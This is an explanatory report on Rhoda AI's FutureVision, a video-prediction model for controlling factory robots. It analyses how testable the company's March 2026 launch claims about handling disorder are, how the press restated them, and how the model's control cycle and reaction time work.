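# Rhoda AI's claims for FutureVision in unpredictable industrial environments

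## What is Rhoda AI, and why is disorder hard for factory robots?

Rhoda AI is a robotics company in Palo Alto, California, that develops AI models to control robots in factories and warehouses. After working without publicity for 18 months, it launched on 10 March 2026 with FutureVision, the model that runs its robots and that it expects to license to other firms eventually. Its launch announcement also reported $450 million of Series A funding, usually a start-up's first major round from venture investors. Sources differ on who led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (2026) names Premji Invest, TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026) names Khosla Ventures, and WSGR, the law firm that advised Rhoda on the deal, lists ten backers as leading it together. The amount is undisputed, and both SiliconANGLE and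 Sriram's Reuters article, *Rhoda AI raises $450 million at $1.7 billion valuation*, put the valuation at $1.7 billion.

The chief executive, Jagdeep Singh, previously co-founded and ran QuantumScape, which develops solid-state batteries for electric cars. Slush's *Jagdeep Singh*, a conference biography, also credits him with founding Infinera, Lightera and Raxium. Eric Ryan Chan, the chief science officer, came from computer vision. He studied at Yale and then went to Stanford for a doctorate on generative models of 3D objects and scenes, according to NVIDIA's *Eric Ryan Chan*. One of his supervisors, Gordon Wetzstein, is now also part of Rhoda's team. Chan left the AI start-up World Labs in September 2024, according to The Org's *Eric Chan*, which fits the start date implied by Rhoda's 18 months in stealth. Andrew Wooten, the chief product officer, oversees product strategy and finance,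 and previously ran sales at Crimson Education, according to RAISE Summit's *Andrew Wooten*.

Rhoda chose factories and warehouses over homes partly for the money. Wooten told the technology columnist John Koetsier, in the interview *Rhoda AI*, that many of these sites run three shifts a day and that handling one workstation can cost upwards of $200,000 or $300,000 a year. Another reason he gave was that a factory or warehouse is "a more structured environment" than a hospital or hotel, and he wanted early uses with "some variability, but bounded". The disorder at issue is therefore fairly modest, such as boxes that come in crooked, parts that lie at odd angles in a bin, and packaging that tears. A new worker would hardly notice most of it, but it can be enough to stop a conventional robot from doing the job.

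### Robots that follow a programmed path

Conventional industrial robots, such as the arms that Fanuc and KUKA sell, repeat a pre-programmed path. Typically a technician moves the arm to each point of the job, stores the point, and sets the speed and when the gripper closes. The controller then drives the arm through the stored points all day. Their great strength is repeatability, which Messina and Marvel (2019) distinguish from accuracy. A repeatable arm returns its tool tip to the same programmed spot with a small, known error, but that spot may be wrong. If a part has shifted by two centimetres, the arm still goes to the programmed spot and ends up two centimetres off. The operation then fails, or the part or the robot is damaged.

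Engineers get around this by using trays, clamps and mechanical stops to hold every part where the program needs it. *Enabling Robot Agility in Manufacturing Kitting Applications*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paper by Kootbally, Schlenoff and colleagues, observes that robots mostly perform best where objects are in well-known, predictable locations. Craig Schlenoff, who led a research group at NIST, said in ASME's *Quest for Robotic Grace* that if a part is in a slightly different place, the robot "fails at its job".

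A robot might have to slit the tape on a cardboard box, fold back the flaps and lift out the contents. Its stored path is set for a box that sits square against a stop. If the seam is 40 cm long and the box arrives turned ten degrees about its centre, each end of the seam is about 3.5 cm to the side of the path (20 cm × sin 10°). The blade then meets the gap between the flaps only at the middle and cuts into cardboard everywhere else.

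A camera can fix that fault. If software finds the corners of the box in an image, it can calculate how far the box has turned and rotate every stored point by the same ten degrees. In *Agile Robotics for Industrial Applications*, Schlenoff, Kootbally and Karpas (2021) credit falling sensor costs, especially for laser scanning, with making robot systems affordable for small and medium-sized firms. Rhoda's description of traditional robots as "largely limited to pre-programmed trajectories" is therefore a little too simple, because there are options between a blind arm and a general-purpose AI model.

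The torn box is harder. Rotating the stored points won't help if the flap the gripper should grasp has come off or folded under another flap. An engineer would have to foresee the tear, write a test for it and program another way into the box. The engineer would then have to do the same for a crushed corner, a second strip of tape and a box lying on its side. Each case takes engineering time, and the list of possible cases has no natural end.

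Conventional factory robots also have trouble recovering when something goes wrong. Control is *open loop* when a machine carries out a plan without checking the result, and *closed loop* when it observes the result of its action and corrects itself. A conventional arm controls its own joints in a closed loop. Sensors measure the joint angles and the controller constantly corrects them, which makes the arm's movements repeatable. In a simple installation, however, the arm handles the box in an open loop. If the flap slips out of the gripper, the arm makes the folding motion anyway and goes on to the next stored point. Better installations have a sensor that detects the empty gripper, but detecting a failure doesn't mean the robot can recover from it. The usual outcome, as Schlenoff described it in Nextgov's *Why Commerce Wants Robots to Fix Themselves* (2016), is that when a part drops out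 of a gripper, that section of the plant has to shut down.

Somebody then has to walk over, clear the mess and restart the machine. An *intervention* is any time a person must help, reset or correct the robot. Even a low rate of interventions adds up, so a robot that succeeds 99% of the time may look superb in a video and still frustrate a plant manager. If it handles one box every two minutes around the clock, it gets through 720 a day and needs a person about seven times, at moments nobody can schedule.

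### Robots that learn from recordings

The next approach replaces the stored path with learning. In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot through the task, using joysticks and a headset or gloves with sensors, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A neural network trained on enough of these recordings, called teleoperation data, can produce suitable movements from new camera images. Nobody has to write a rule for the turned box, as long as the recordings include boxes turned in enough different ways.

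Rhoda and its competitors disagree mostly about that proviso. Rhoda's founders rely heavily on a comparison with how developers train language models. A developer first trains a model on an enormous and very general body of data (*pre-training*), then trains it further on a much smaller set that fits the job at hand (*post-training*). Wooten's example is ChatGPT, which he said OpenAI pre-trained on effectively all the text on the internet and then fine-tuned with about 10,000 sample questions and answers. The small set was enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed from the large one.

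There is no internet-sized collection of robot recordings to train on, so many laboratories have started with someone else's model, pre-trained on images and text, and post-trained it on teleoperation data. The result is a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, which Wooten called the big paradigm of 2025.

Wooten's objection is that the borrowed part contributes only recognition and verbal reasoning, so the model can pick out a bottle in a picture and list the steps for putting it away. The model has to learn from the robot recordings alone how to reach for the bottle, how firmly to hold it, and what happens when it tips, and he considers those recordings "grossly insufficient". Developers responded by collecting more. He mentioned efforts of 70,000 and 100,000 hours, and one announcement of 700,000. He says this began to work for very specific tasks, but never reliably enough for production.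 He treats reliability as a special case of generalization, since a robot is only reliable if it can handle whatever version of the task turns up. That seems right for problems like the torn box, but less so for a worn-out motor or a loose cable.

Singh considers the lack of variety in teleoperation data a bigger problem than its quantity. People plan and stage every session, so the recordings mostly cover situations the planners thought of. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he sees the same weakness in simulation, because people still design the scenes and leave out rare cases, however detailed the physics. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by SiliconANGLE, he gives the example of a phone lying at a different angle from the ones in the training data, which "might be enough to cause the model to fail". This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those in actual use is called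 *distribution shift*. *Why We Backed Rhoda AI* (2026), by Mayfield, one of the company's investors, blames distribution shift for the many robots that performed flawlessly in the laboratory and then failed in a real factory.

This account of the problem comes from Rhoda, which sells the proposed solution. Others who work on similar designs agree that robot data is scarce. *mimic-video* (2025) describes a robot controller built around a video model that stays frozen so that nobody has to train it on "scarce robot action data". Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, likewise combine internet video with robot video and report higher data efficiency. Both groups are arguing for their own video-based systems, so neither is neutral. Chan was among the guests on *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, an episode of the podcast RoboPapers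 that introduces the problem in much the same way, as one of getting enough data and then teaching new skills quickly.

Wooten's stronger claim, that virtually none of the learning robots has moved from the laboratory into real deployment, deserves more caution because he is describing his competitors. His account of VLA training is also out of date. Some newer VLA models train on web data, first-person video filmed by people and recordings from several kinds of robot, and their instructions can include generated images of the next intended state. The contrast between models trained on language and models trained on video is therefore less sharp now than it was in 2025.

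Rhoda proposes a third approach, which is to change the pre-training data. It pre-trains on hundreds of millions of internet videos, in which things fall, fold, slide and tear in far more ways than any laboratory could stage, and uses only a small amount of teleoperation data for post-training. Wooten traces the idea to Chan's earlier research on generating 3D scenes. That field had also been short of data, and researchers had either simulated scenes or captured them with special cameras. Chan found a way to use ordinary images, which are practically unlimited. Internet video is similarly abundant, but a clip of somebody opening a box contains no motor commands for a robot arm. To get from video to movement, Rhoda uses what it calls a Direct Video Action (DVA) model, in which one model predicts a short video of what should happen next and a second model turns that video into movement.

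Rhoda emphasizes that its DVA model runs in closed loop. This clearly distinguishes it from the programmed arm, but less so from VLA models, which generally also take in new camera images as they work. However often a robot checks its cameras, it can still mishandle a torn flap if nothing in its training has prepared it for one. The case for Rhoda's approach over a VLA model therefore rests mainly on the claim that video pre-training helps the robot respond better to what the cameras pick up.

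### A familiar task and a new one

"Disorder" covers situations that require different things of a robot. For a robot that has learned to open a certain kind of box, a turned box or a change in lighting is *variation within a known task*. The goal is the same, and the training recordings probably contain something similar. A torn flap is also variation within the task, but less like the recordings. A padded envelope is a *new item*. The robot must still get the contents out, but the movements it has learned may not work. Sorting those contents into kits for an assembly line would be a *new task*, with a different goal and sequence of steps.

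Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda's robots can learn a fairly complicated task from eight to ten hours of robot data, which is not much if the robot then does the job permanently. But he described a warehouse where workers pack kits and a new type of item arrives every couple of hours. He conceded that a method requiring hours of new recordings for each item "practically doesn't work" there.

Singh's example of a phone at an unfamiliar angle is similar to the turned box, since both involve a known object in a known task. Handling such cases would be very useful to a factory that works with the same few products all year. Rhoda AI's launch announcement covers a wider range, grouping "shifting layouts, previously unseen objects, and unpredictable workflows" together as the variability that many VLA models struggle with. A robot might cope very well with a shifted layout and still need a day of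 new recordings before it could handle a new object.

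## What exactly did Rhoda claim in March 2026?

In its press release of 10 March 2026, Rhoda said it had designed FutureVision to handle disorderly factories, explained why the design should work, and reported two results from industrial sites. It did not quite say that the system can handle such factories. The design goal, the explanation and the results need different kinds of evidence, although they often appear in the same paragraph.

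### Aims, descriptions and results

Most of what Rhoda wrote about unpredictable conditions describes an aim. Rhoda AI introduced FutureVision as "designed to operate beyond controlled laboratory demonstrations", and Singh says in the release that the systems "are designed to adapt to real-world variability". In the closing paragraph about the company, Rhoda "aims to enable" robots that adapt, generalize and work autonomously. Licensing to other firms is "expected over time". No robot failure in a factory could show these statements to be false, because they describe only what Rhoda intends or expects.

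The descriptions of the system are firmer, because Rhoda's engineers are in a position to know how it was built and how it runs. They cover the pre-training on internet video, the post-training on robot data, and the loop in which the finished system observes, predicts, acts and observes again. Some of the descriptions also make claims about performance, though. Rhoda wrote that the system "updates its behavior dynamically as conditions change", which is roughly what any closed loop does, and that the result is "accurate physics-aware control in real time". The release contains no measurement of that accuracy. It also contains no measurement of the "strong prior on motion", meaning the expectations about movement that the model brings to a new scene. The number of training videos doesn't show how much the model learned from them.

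Rhoda reported its results in two sentences. It said its technology "has already demonstrated autonomous operation in production environments". It also said that in a manufacturing evaluation the robot processed components in under two minutes per cycle, without human intervention, and beat the customer's targets.

Rhoda described production environments as places "where robots must handle continuously changing materials, layouts, and workflows". This is a statement about factories in general, and it would be true even if Rhoda's own robot had worked at a bench where nothing changed. Rhoda very likely meant more than this, since a customer with a perfectly steady job could buy a conventional arm, but it didn't say what had changed around its robot or how the robot had coped.

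The plainest statement in the release that the system adapts comes from an investor. Jens Wiese, a managing partner at the venture firm Leitmotif and a former Volkswagen Group executive, praised "its ability to adapt to conditions that typically require human intervention". Wiese's background probably makes him a better judge of factory robots than most investors, but Leitmotif has money in the company. He also said that the real challenge with highly variable tasks is to deliver consistent and reliable output in production, as opposed to solving the task once. An evaluation of unstated length does little to show that the system meets that demanding standard.

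Sandesh Patnam of Premji Invest, another backer, expects the first company that deploys capable robots at scale to collect data that helps it capture "the long tail of real world edge cases", the many situations that are individually rare but together common. This suggests that much of the long tail had not yet been captured in March.

### The disorder Rhoda had in mind

In the release, Rhoda said many VLA models struggle with shifting layouts, previously unseen objects and unpredictable workflows. It also said robots in production must handle changing materials, layouts and workflows. This second list doesn't include unseen objects, and Rhoda didn't report any result in the release with an object that was new to the robot.

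Singh added to these lists in interviews. On TBPN, a live technology talk show, he said that the real world has a much broader diversity "of settings, of configurations, of objects, lighting" than a laboratory. A change in lighting alters how a box looks to the camera, but not the movements needed to handle it. In the example he gave Bloomberg, the phone lying at an unfamiliar angle, the movement has to change as well, because the gripper must approach from another side.

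Singh called the most extreme situations corner cases. His example was a self-driving car that came across a woman on a bicycle chasing a chicken into the street. He said nobody will find that twice in a set of training data, yet a machine in the real world has to deal with such things. These cases are so different from a change in lighting that no single test could cover both.

The terms also don't specify the degree of change. A layout shift could be a table nudged by two centimetres or a warehouse packing line moved to the opposite wall. An unpredictable workflow might mean that boxes arrive in random order, or that a supervisor changes the job at noon. Rhoda could fairly claim success on the mild version of each while a customer expected the severe one.

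"Previously unseen" is also ambiguous because it could mean absent from all the model's training data or only from its robot recordings. Singh told TBPN that, in Rhoda's view, the model "has seen almost anything" that exists in reality, thanks to the internet videos. If that is right, hardly any object is new to the model, and "unseen" can only have the second meaning. An outsider could test that meaning fairly easily by bringing some objects and checking them against the recordings for the task, whereas checking the first would require searching hundreds of millions of videos. The second is also fairer to test, since Rhoda's argument is that web video makes up for what the robot recordings lack.

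Neither list includes problems the robot causes itself, such as a dropped part or a half-folded flap it has let go of. SiliconANGLE did mention "failure states" among the things online videos can supply, but the nearest thing to a claim about recovery in the release is the description of the loop, in which the system looks again after every movement. Rhoda also left out people reaching into the workspace, dirty camera lenses and worn grippers, all of which are common in factories.

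### Which claims could turn out to be false

The table takes the main statements in the release and asks what it would take to check each of them.

| Rhoda's statement | Kind | Could someone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems "designed to adapt to real-world variability" | Aim | No. Failure in use wouldn't contradict it. |
| Licensing to partners "expected over time" | Aim | Barely. Rhoda gave no date. |
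| Pre-training on hundreds of millions of videos | Description | Yes, with access to the training records. |
| A new cycle "every few hundred milliseconds" | Description | Yes, by timing the running system. Reuters gave a conflicting rate. |
| "Accurate physics-aware control in real time" | Description mixed with performance | Only once Rhoda states a permitted error and a deadline. |
| New tasks "often" need "as little as ten hours" of teleoperation data | Performance | Partly. It gives the low end of a range and no high end. |
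| "Autonomous operation in production environments" | Result | Partly. The site, the task and the duration are missing. |
| A cycle under two minutes, no intervention, targets beaten | Result | Yes, if the customer opened its records. |

Rhoda's claims about speed and amounts of data are the easiest to check. Its claims about handling unpredictable conditions are the reason to be interested in FutureVision, but most are too vague to be proven false.

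People often shorten Rhoda's claim to "FutureVision adapts in real time", which combines two separate points from the release. There, "adapt" follows "designed to", and "real time" appears in the sentence about accurate control. The short version is still a reasonable summary of what the company wanted readers to believe, so it is worth asking what would make it false.

On a weak reading, the claim means only that the robot's movements depend on fresh camera images. Somebody could test this by turning the box while the arm is reaching for it. If the arm continues to where the flap used to be, the claim is false. But a robot could pass this test and still be useless, for example by following the flap to its new position and tearing it off. Many VLA-controlled robots would also pass the test.

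A factory manager would care about a stronger reading, in which the robot changes what it does soon enough and well enough to finish the job without help. A fair test would choose the disturbances in advance, such as turning the box by up to 30 degrees or swapping it for a dented one, apply them at random moments, and include a matching set of undisturbed runs. If the robot opened 98 out of 100 boxes when left alone but only 60 out of 100 when somebody turned the box midway, the claim that it adapts would be false for that disturbance.

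"Real time" also needs a deadline. Engineers use the term for a response that arrives before the process needs it, so the deadline depends on the job. A one-second delay is harmless when the box is lying still but far too long when it is sliding off the bench.

The number of runs matters because even an unreliable robot can have a good streak. A robot that needs help with a random 5% of boxes will still handle thirty in a row unaided about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). "Without human intervention" therefore means little unless we know how many cycles the robot completed.

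Rhoda gave no failure rate or range of operating conditions in the release, and Singh gave neither on TBPN. Without them, buyers have no stated standard to hold the company to, and Rhoda could blame any failure on conditions it never promised to cover. Launch announcements rarely include such figures, so their absence doesn't suggest that the system works badly.

Singh told TBPN that Rhoda wanted a robot that could lift 25 kilograms all day, and that it was aiming for a working life of three years. Both hardware targets can be tested. A comparable target for handling disorder might be the share of boxes the robot opens without help when they arrive at any angle, with any one flap torn.

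### How Singh and the press put it

Singh was blunter in conversation than Rhoda was in its release. Rhoda wrote in the release that many VLA models "still struggle" with variability, while Singh said of the same models on TBPN that "they fail if you move the model into the real world". He also described Rhoda's own system more strongly in the Bloomberg interview, as "able to generalize", than the release did, as "designed to adapt". The Bloomberg claim is more useful because it could be proved wrong, for example by placing a phone at twenty new angles and counting how often the robot picks it up.

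Rhoda's ambitions go well beyond phones and boxes. In the release, the company said it was building a model "to bring general intelligence into the physical world", and Singh's launch post used the even broader phrase "physical AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Physical AGI would extend that to manual work, which is far beyond any of the results in the release.

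Singh was much more careful when he talked to his investor Mayfield about what Rhoda would sell first. He said it was important not to "boil the ocean" and that the company should begin with a specific problem it could solve "with high confidence". He described the first tasks as relatively well-defined, but too variable for programmed robots or VLA models. Fully general work would come "eventually", after robots in the field had collected more data and the models had improved. Singh made this far narrower promise on launch day, the same day he claimed the model had seen almost anything. The narrower promise is easier to believe and agrees with Wooten's later remark that he wanted early uses with bounded variability, so it is probably the better guide to what a customer could expect.

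Rhoda's technical post of the same month, *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, said that the company's models perform complex, long tasks "reliably" after about ten hours of robot data. The press release made no such direct claim about reliability. The post was more cautious about generality, and described the company as "building towards" generalist robots.

The press coverage was less cautious. Sriram reported for Reuters that Rhoda had unveiled a system "it says can handle the unpredictability of industrial environments". Sriram attributed this to the company, but "can handle" is a claim about what the system does, which repeated failures would refute. It would be unfair to call this a mistake, because Rhoda may well have told Reuters more than it published. Sriram also reported a statement that isn't in the release, that manufacturers and logistics operators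 could deploy robots "without rebuilding existing systems".

That extra statement doesn't quite match what Singh said on TBPN. He said Rhoda was building its own robots because it couldn't find any on the market that met its requirements. One was that the arm respond linearly, since flexible or springy parts are hard for an AI model to predict. Some customers wanted the model to run the KUKA arms they already owned, and he thought this would be straightforward, but Rhoda was concentrating at first on selling the robot and model together. Fitting FutureVision into existing equipment was therefore largely a plan in March.

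Sriram also wrote that industry experts expect reliability, safety certification and cost to remain the main hurdles for general-purpose robots. Rhoda didn't discuss certification or the price of its system in the release.

Two days later, *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026), in the trade publication The Robot Report, made a similar change, from Rhoda's "aims to enable" to "claims it can enable". The article also repeated Rhoda's sentence about autonomous operation in production environments almost word for word, without attribution, under a heading about the company gaining real-world experience. SiliconANGLE went further and stated in its own voice that teleoperation cannot give a robot the means to adapt and that online videos fill the gap. This is Rhoda's central argument, which other robotics companies dispute.

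Other outlets were more careful not to present Rhoda's claims as their own. Robotics 24/7's *Rhoda AI exits stealth mode with $450M Series A* introduces its account of FutureVision with "which it described as", and Tech Edition's *Rhoda AI launches with US$450 million to push robotics beyond lab environments* uses the phrase "designed to address that gap".

None of the articles by Sriram, SiliconANGLE and The Robot Report quotes a customer or describes a test by anyone independent of Rhoda. The Robot Report's version of the production claim is Rhoda's own sentence without the word "already", so the claim's appearance in several places does not show that several reporters confirmed it.

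## How does FutureVision work, and how fast can it react to a change?

FutureVision controls a robot by repeating a short cycle of prediction, movement and observation. Rhoda's technical post describes the underlying DVA design as a robot policy, a rule for turning what a robot observes into what it does, "with the video model directly responsible for decision-making". Each control cycle is far shorter than the two-minute cycle in Rhoda's factory evaluation, which was the time the robot took for a whole job. If a control cycle lasts a quarter of a second, a two-minute job contains 480 of them.

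### One round of the cycle

The video model's main input is its *context*, the stretch of past video it can use when it predicts. According to the technical post, the context runs to hundreds of frames, while most VLA models have only a few. At ten frames a second, 300 frames would cover the last half minute. If a robot has slit the tape on a cardboard box and must now fold back a flap, its context might include the blade moving along the seam, the arm drawing back, and the box in its current state. The model could then still use a step that has left no visible trace on the box.

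The model also receives the robot's joint readings, known as proprioception, which should help when the arm blocks the camera's view of the gripper. The post mentions language as another possible input. Wooten told Koetsier in July 2026 that Rhoda "would likely" use a separate language model to handle the conversation with the operator and break spoken requests into short instructions. An instruction such as "pick up the tennis ball" would then influence the video that the video model generates. The conversational part was apparently still a plan.

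The causal video model uses these inputs to generate a short video of the robot and its surroundings, which Wooten says is about half a second long. In this case, the video might show the gripper closing on the edge of the flap and the flap starting to rise. The model is *causal* because it predicts future frames from past frames only. Many video generators instead produce all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. That works for making films, but a robot has no later frames to use.

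A prediction can serve as a decision because post-training uses recordings of this particular robot doing this particular job properly. When the model then sees a slit box and a waiting gripper, it predicts the most likely continuation, in which the gripper goes to the flap and lifts it, and the rest of the system tries to make that happen. But in a scene unlike any of the recordings, the most likely continuation may be a poor thing to do.

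The predicted video then goes to the *inverse dynamics model*, which computes the movements that would produce the change in the video. If the gripper is 3 cm from the flap in one frame and 2 cm away in the next, the model outputs the joint movements that bring it a centimetre closer. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a survey of robot controllers built on video models, defines the task as inferring the *most plausible* action between two observations. There is often more than one possible action. For example, Rhoda's current hardware is an industrial arm with seven degrees of freedom (in effect, seven joints). Six are enough to put a gripper at a given point and angle, so this arm can hold the gripper in the same place with its elbow in various positions.

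The inverse dynamics model has to learn from robot recordings, which include both images and movements. In principle, the robot doesn't have to perform the task well in these recordings, because one in which the gripper misses the flap still shows which movement led to which change in the picture. This is one attraction of splitting the system in two, since the video model chooses what to do and the inverse dynamics model only has to carry it out. NVIDIA also suggests that it is usually easier to work out an action from its desired result than directly from an instruction, but lists this as a hypothesis because researchers haven't yet made clean, matched comparisons.

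Finally, the robot moves and the cameras record what happened. These real frames replace the predicted ones in the context. If the flap came up only halfway, the next prediction starts from a half-raised flap, whatever the previous predicted video showed.

### Why real frames stop errors from building up

A video model can also continue from its own output. It generates half a second of video, adds this to its context, generates the next half second, and so on. Small errors tend to grow during this process, called an autoregressive rollout, because the model generates each new segment from video that already contains mistakes.

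If each half-second prediction puts the flap 2 mm too far to the left, then after the 20 predictions in a ten-second rollout, the flap in the video is 4 cm from the real one. In practice the error can grow faster, because a slightly distorted flap is unlike the flaps in the training videos, which makes the next prediction less accurate. When real frames replace the predicted ones after every round, each prediction starts from the flap's true position and the error stays at around 2 mm.

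This corrects errors in the model's picture of the world, but it can't undo physical damage, such as a flap torn by the gripper. The model can also repeat a mistake. If it always predicts that a grasp a centimetre to the left of the flap will succeed, it will miss, receive an accurate image of the miss, and may well miss again. Rhoda's long context could help because it retains the failed attempts, but only if the model has learned in training to try something else after repeated failures.

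Wooten told Koetsier that the model could predict 30 seconds ahead by feeding its predictions back in, and that for a puzzle it could generate a tree of possible futures and pick one that ends in a solution. He thought this could help a robot choose between ways to assemble something, but he doubted the value of predicting what a human operator would do 30 seconds from now. Longer predictions would also be slow. Wooten said Rhoda's video model runs at twice real time, so one 30-second future would take 15 seconds to generate, and four would take a minute on the same hardware. He described a single short prediction per round as the baseline.

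### Training on clean frames

Rhoda's training method, which it calls *context amortization*, suits a model that will always have real frames to continue from. The method is easier to understand with some background on diffusion models, which include most current video generators. To build one, a developer adds random noise to videos and trains a neural network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new video over several passes.

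A model that continues an existing video also needs a history of earlier frames. The simplest way to train one is to give it a clean history, add noise to the next frame, and score the model on how well it restores that frame. This closely resembles how the model is used on the robot, but it wastes computation. With a history of 300 frames, the computer has to process all 300 to learn from a single prediction.

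In context amortization, the model predicts frame 2 of a clip from frame 1, frame 3 from frames 1 and 2, and so on to the end. The earlier frames are always free of noise. The *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, counts all of these predictions, so the computation needed to process one long history is spread, or amortized, over hundreds of them. The model also trains on histories of every length, which is useful for a robot that has just been switched on and has little history.

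Each frame has to appear both as a noisy target and as clean context for the frames after it. A common way to do this is to feed the network both a noisy and a clean version of the clip and block the connections that would reveal the answer. For example, noisy frame 100 can draw on clean frames 1 to 99, but not on clean frame 100.

*Diffusion forcing*, a method that researchers at MIT introduced in 2024, also learns from every position, but it adds a separate random amount of noise to each frame. The model therefore learns to predict from partly noisy histories. This prepares it well for long rollouts, in which the history consists of its own imperfect frames. But it makes fine detail harder to learn from the past, since noise may hide something the model needs, such as the thin edge of a flap. Rhoda's robot normally works from clean camera frames, so training on clean frames matches its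 everyday use better. The drawback of training on clean frames should show up in 30-second rollouts, where the history gradually fills with generated frames unlike those the model trained on.

### Predicting the next movement during the current one

Wooten said most video models take about 30 seconds to generate a video, which is too slow for controlling a robot. He said Rhoda spent much of its first year and a half making its model fast and accurate enough for that.

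The first is *KV caching*, which developers also use to speed up language models. A transformer, the type of neural network used in most language and video models, converts each frame into sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later frames. In a causal model, a new frame cannot change the keys and values of earlier frames, so the computer can store and reuse them. If five frames arrive after a history of 300, the computer has to process only those five. If later frames could influence earlier ones, it would have to process all 305 again. When real frames replace predicted ones, the computer discards the stored values for the predictions and keeps everything older.

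Even so, each prediction takes time, and a robot that stopped to wait for every one would move in jerks. Rhoda uses *leapfrog inference*, in which the robot carries out one prediction while the model computes the next. Suppose that each prediction covers 500 milliseconds (ms) and takes 250 ms to compute. The model starts with the frames available at time zero and finishes at 250 ms. The first half of its predicted video now covers time that has already passed, when the robot was carrying out the previous prediction. The robot therefore carries out only the second half, from 250 to 500 ms, while the model computes a new prediction from newer frames. In this simplified example, the robot doesn't have to stop between predictions.

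The handover is difficult because the arm keeps moving while the model computes. If the arm moves 5 cm in that time, a prediction from its old position is 5 cm out of date when it arrives, and the arm might lurch. The model therefore has to account for movement already under way. VLA developers face the same problem. McLeod (2026), in *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times*, describes VLASH, an MIT system that also overlaps computing with movement and estimates the robot's future state to keep the two aligned. Leapfrogging may well be important to FutureVision's speed, but it doesn't require a video model.

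### How often the cycle repeats

Rhoda has described the rate of its control cycle only loosely, and Sriram's figure for Reuters is very different from the others.

| Source | Stated rate | Approximate time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Rhoda AI, press release, March 2026 | "every few hundred milliseconds" | 200 to 500 ms |
| Technical post, March 2026 | "multiple times per second" | 500 ms or less |
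| Sriram, March 2026 | "dozens of times per second" | about 40 ms or less |
| Wooten to Koetsier, July 2026 | "a couple of times a second, or multiple times per second" | 500 ms or less |

Three of the four roughly agree. Wooten avoided giving an exact frequency but later mentioned new inputs "every couple hundred milliseconds", or about five rounds a second. Sriram's rate is at least several times higher and refers to the whole cycle of prediction and movement.

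A faster controller beneath the video model might explain the difference. Wooten said the video prediction could run at the robot or in the cloud, but a "lower-level control task" must run on a computer at the robot. He didn't give a rate for the lower-level task, but industrial arms commonly adjust their joints hundreds of times a second. Or somebody may have counted movements instead of predictions. Half a second of video at 30 frames a second has 15 frames, so if the inverse dynamics model produces one small movement per frame, the arm receives 30 movement commands a second from only a few predictions. Rhoda hasn't said whether either explanation is right.

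A fast joint controller can keep the arm on its planned path when the load is heavier than usual, but it cannot respond to a torn flap because nothing at that level recognizes flaps. When a change shows up only in the camera images, the robot has to wait for a new video prediction, so the slower rates limit how fast it can react.

### A worked example of reaction time

Rhoda hasn't published a reaction time, but Wooten's remarks allow a rough illustration. If the model generates video at twice real time, half a second of video takes 250 ms to generate. The illustration also assumes that the model starts each prediction as soon as it finishes the last, and that the robot switches to each new prediction immediately.

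If somebody knocks the box just before the model takes in new frames, the next prediction includes the change and is ready 250 ms later. If it happens just after, the model first spends 250 ms finishing a prediction based on the old position, then another 250 ms making the corrected one. The robot therefore starts to respond after 250 to 500 ms, or 375 ms on average. An object moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 12.5 to 25 cm in that time.

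These figures leave out the camera's own delay and the time a heavy arm needs to slow down and change direction. Running the model in the cloud would add more delay. Wooten allowed 100 ms to send a prediction to the robot and process it, and argued that enough of the half second would remain for the prediction to be useful. In this example, though, the robot would receive one prediction 350 ms after its starting frames and the next at 600 ms. The first would run out at 500 ms, leaving a 100 ms gap. Rhoda could close the gap with a slightly longer prediction or a faster computer, but the reaction time would still rise to between 350 and 600 ms.

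NVIDIA gives typical figures of 590 to 800 ms per round for controllers that generate full video, and about 190 ms for Pi-0.5, a well-known VLA model. On the same assumptions, the slowest of these video-based controllers would respond after 800 to 1,600 ms and Pi-0.5 after 190 to 380 ms. Rhoda's model would be much faster than the video-based controllers and a little slower than Pi-0.5. This ranking is rough because the timings depend on the hardware and the length of each prediction, and Rhoda's number comes from a remark in an interview.

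### Which kinds of disorder suit this speed

Most of the irregular objects in the earlier examples, such as a turned box or a torn flap, don't move, so it hardly matters whether the robot responds after 250 or 500 ms. If the robot fails with one of them, it will be because the model predicted the wrong movement, and a faster cycle wouldn't help.

The model can also handle steady motion by predicting it. Several past frames of a box on a conveyor belt show how fast the box is moving, so the predicted video can put the gripper where the box will be. If the belt runs at 0.5 metres per second and the model misjudges its speed by 5%, the predicted position will be off by only 1.25 cm after half a second. A programmed robot with a sensor on the belt can do this too, but the video model should also be able to handle less regular motion, such as a bag that sags as the gripper lifts it.

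The full delay applies only to changes that FutureVision did not predict. If the box on the belt catches on a side rail and stops, the robot will spend the next 250 to 500 ms reaching as if the box were still moving. Whether this does harm depends on the arm's speed and its distance from the box. A cautious developer could slow the arm near the box, but each cycle would then take longer.

The robot has little chance of catching a falling part. One that slips out of the gripper drops about 31 cm in 250 ms, and one that rolls off a 90 cm bench hits the floor after about 430 ms. The robot may still be able to pick the part up if it lands within reach, which would save an intervention. Preventing the slip takes a faster response. People tighten their grip on a slipping object within about a tenth of a second, guided by touch. A robot could do something similar with force sensors and a fast local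 controller, without waiting for a new video.

A late reaction is more serious when a person reaches into the workspace, because it can cause an injury. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre in 500 ms. No sensible factory would rely on the video model to prevent a collision, and Wooten said that any robot on a factory or warehouse floor needs an emergency stop. Machine builders normally also use light curtains, scanners or limits on force, which work independently of the program that plans the robot's movements. With those protections in place, FutureVision's reaction time mainly affects how much work the robot gets done.

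### Using the predicted video to inspect the model

The model generates a video before every movement, so engineers can watch what the robot is about to attempt. The technical post presents this as a major advantage and lists three uses for longer rollouts: inspecting the model's decisions, comparing configurations and verifying safe behaviour.

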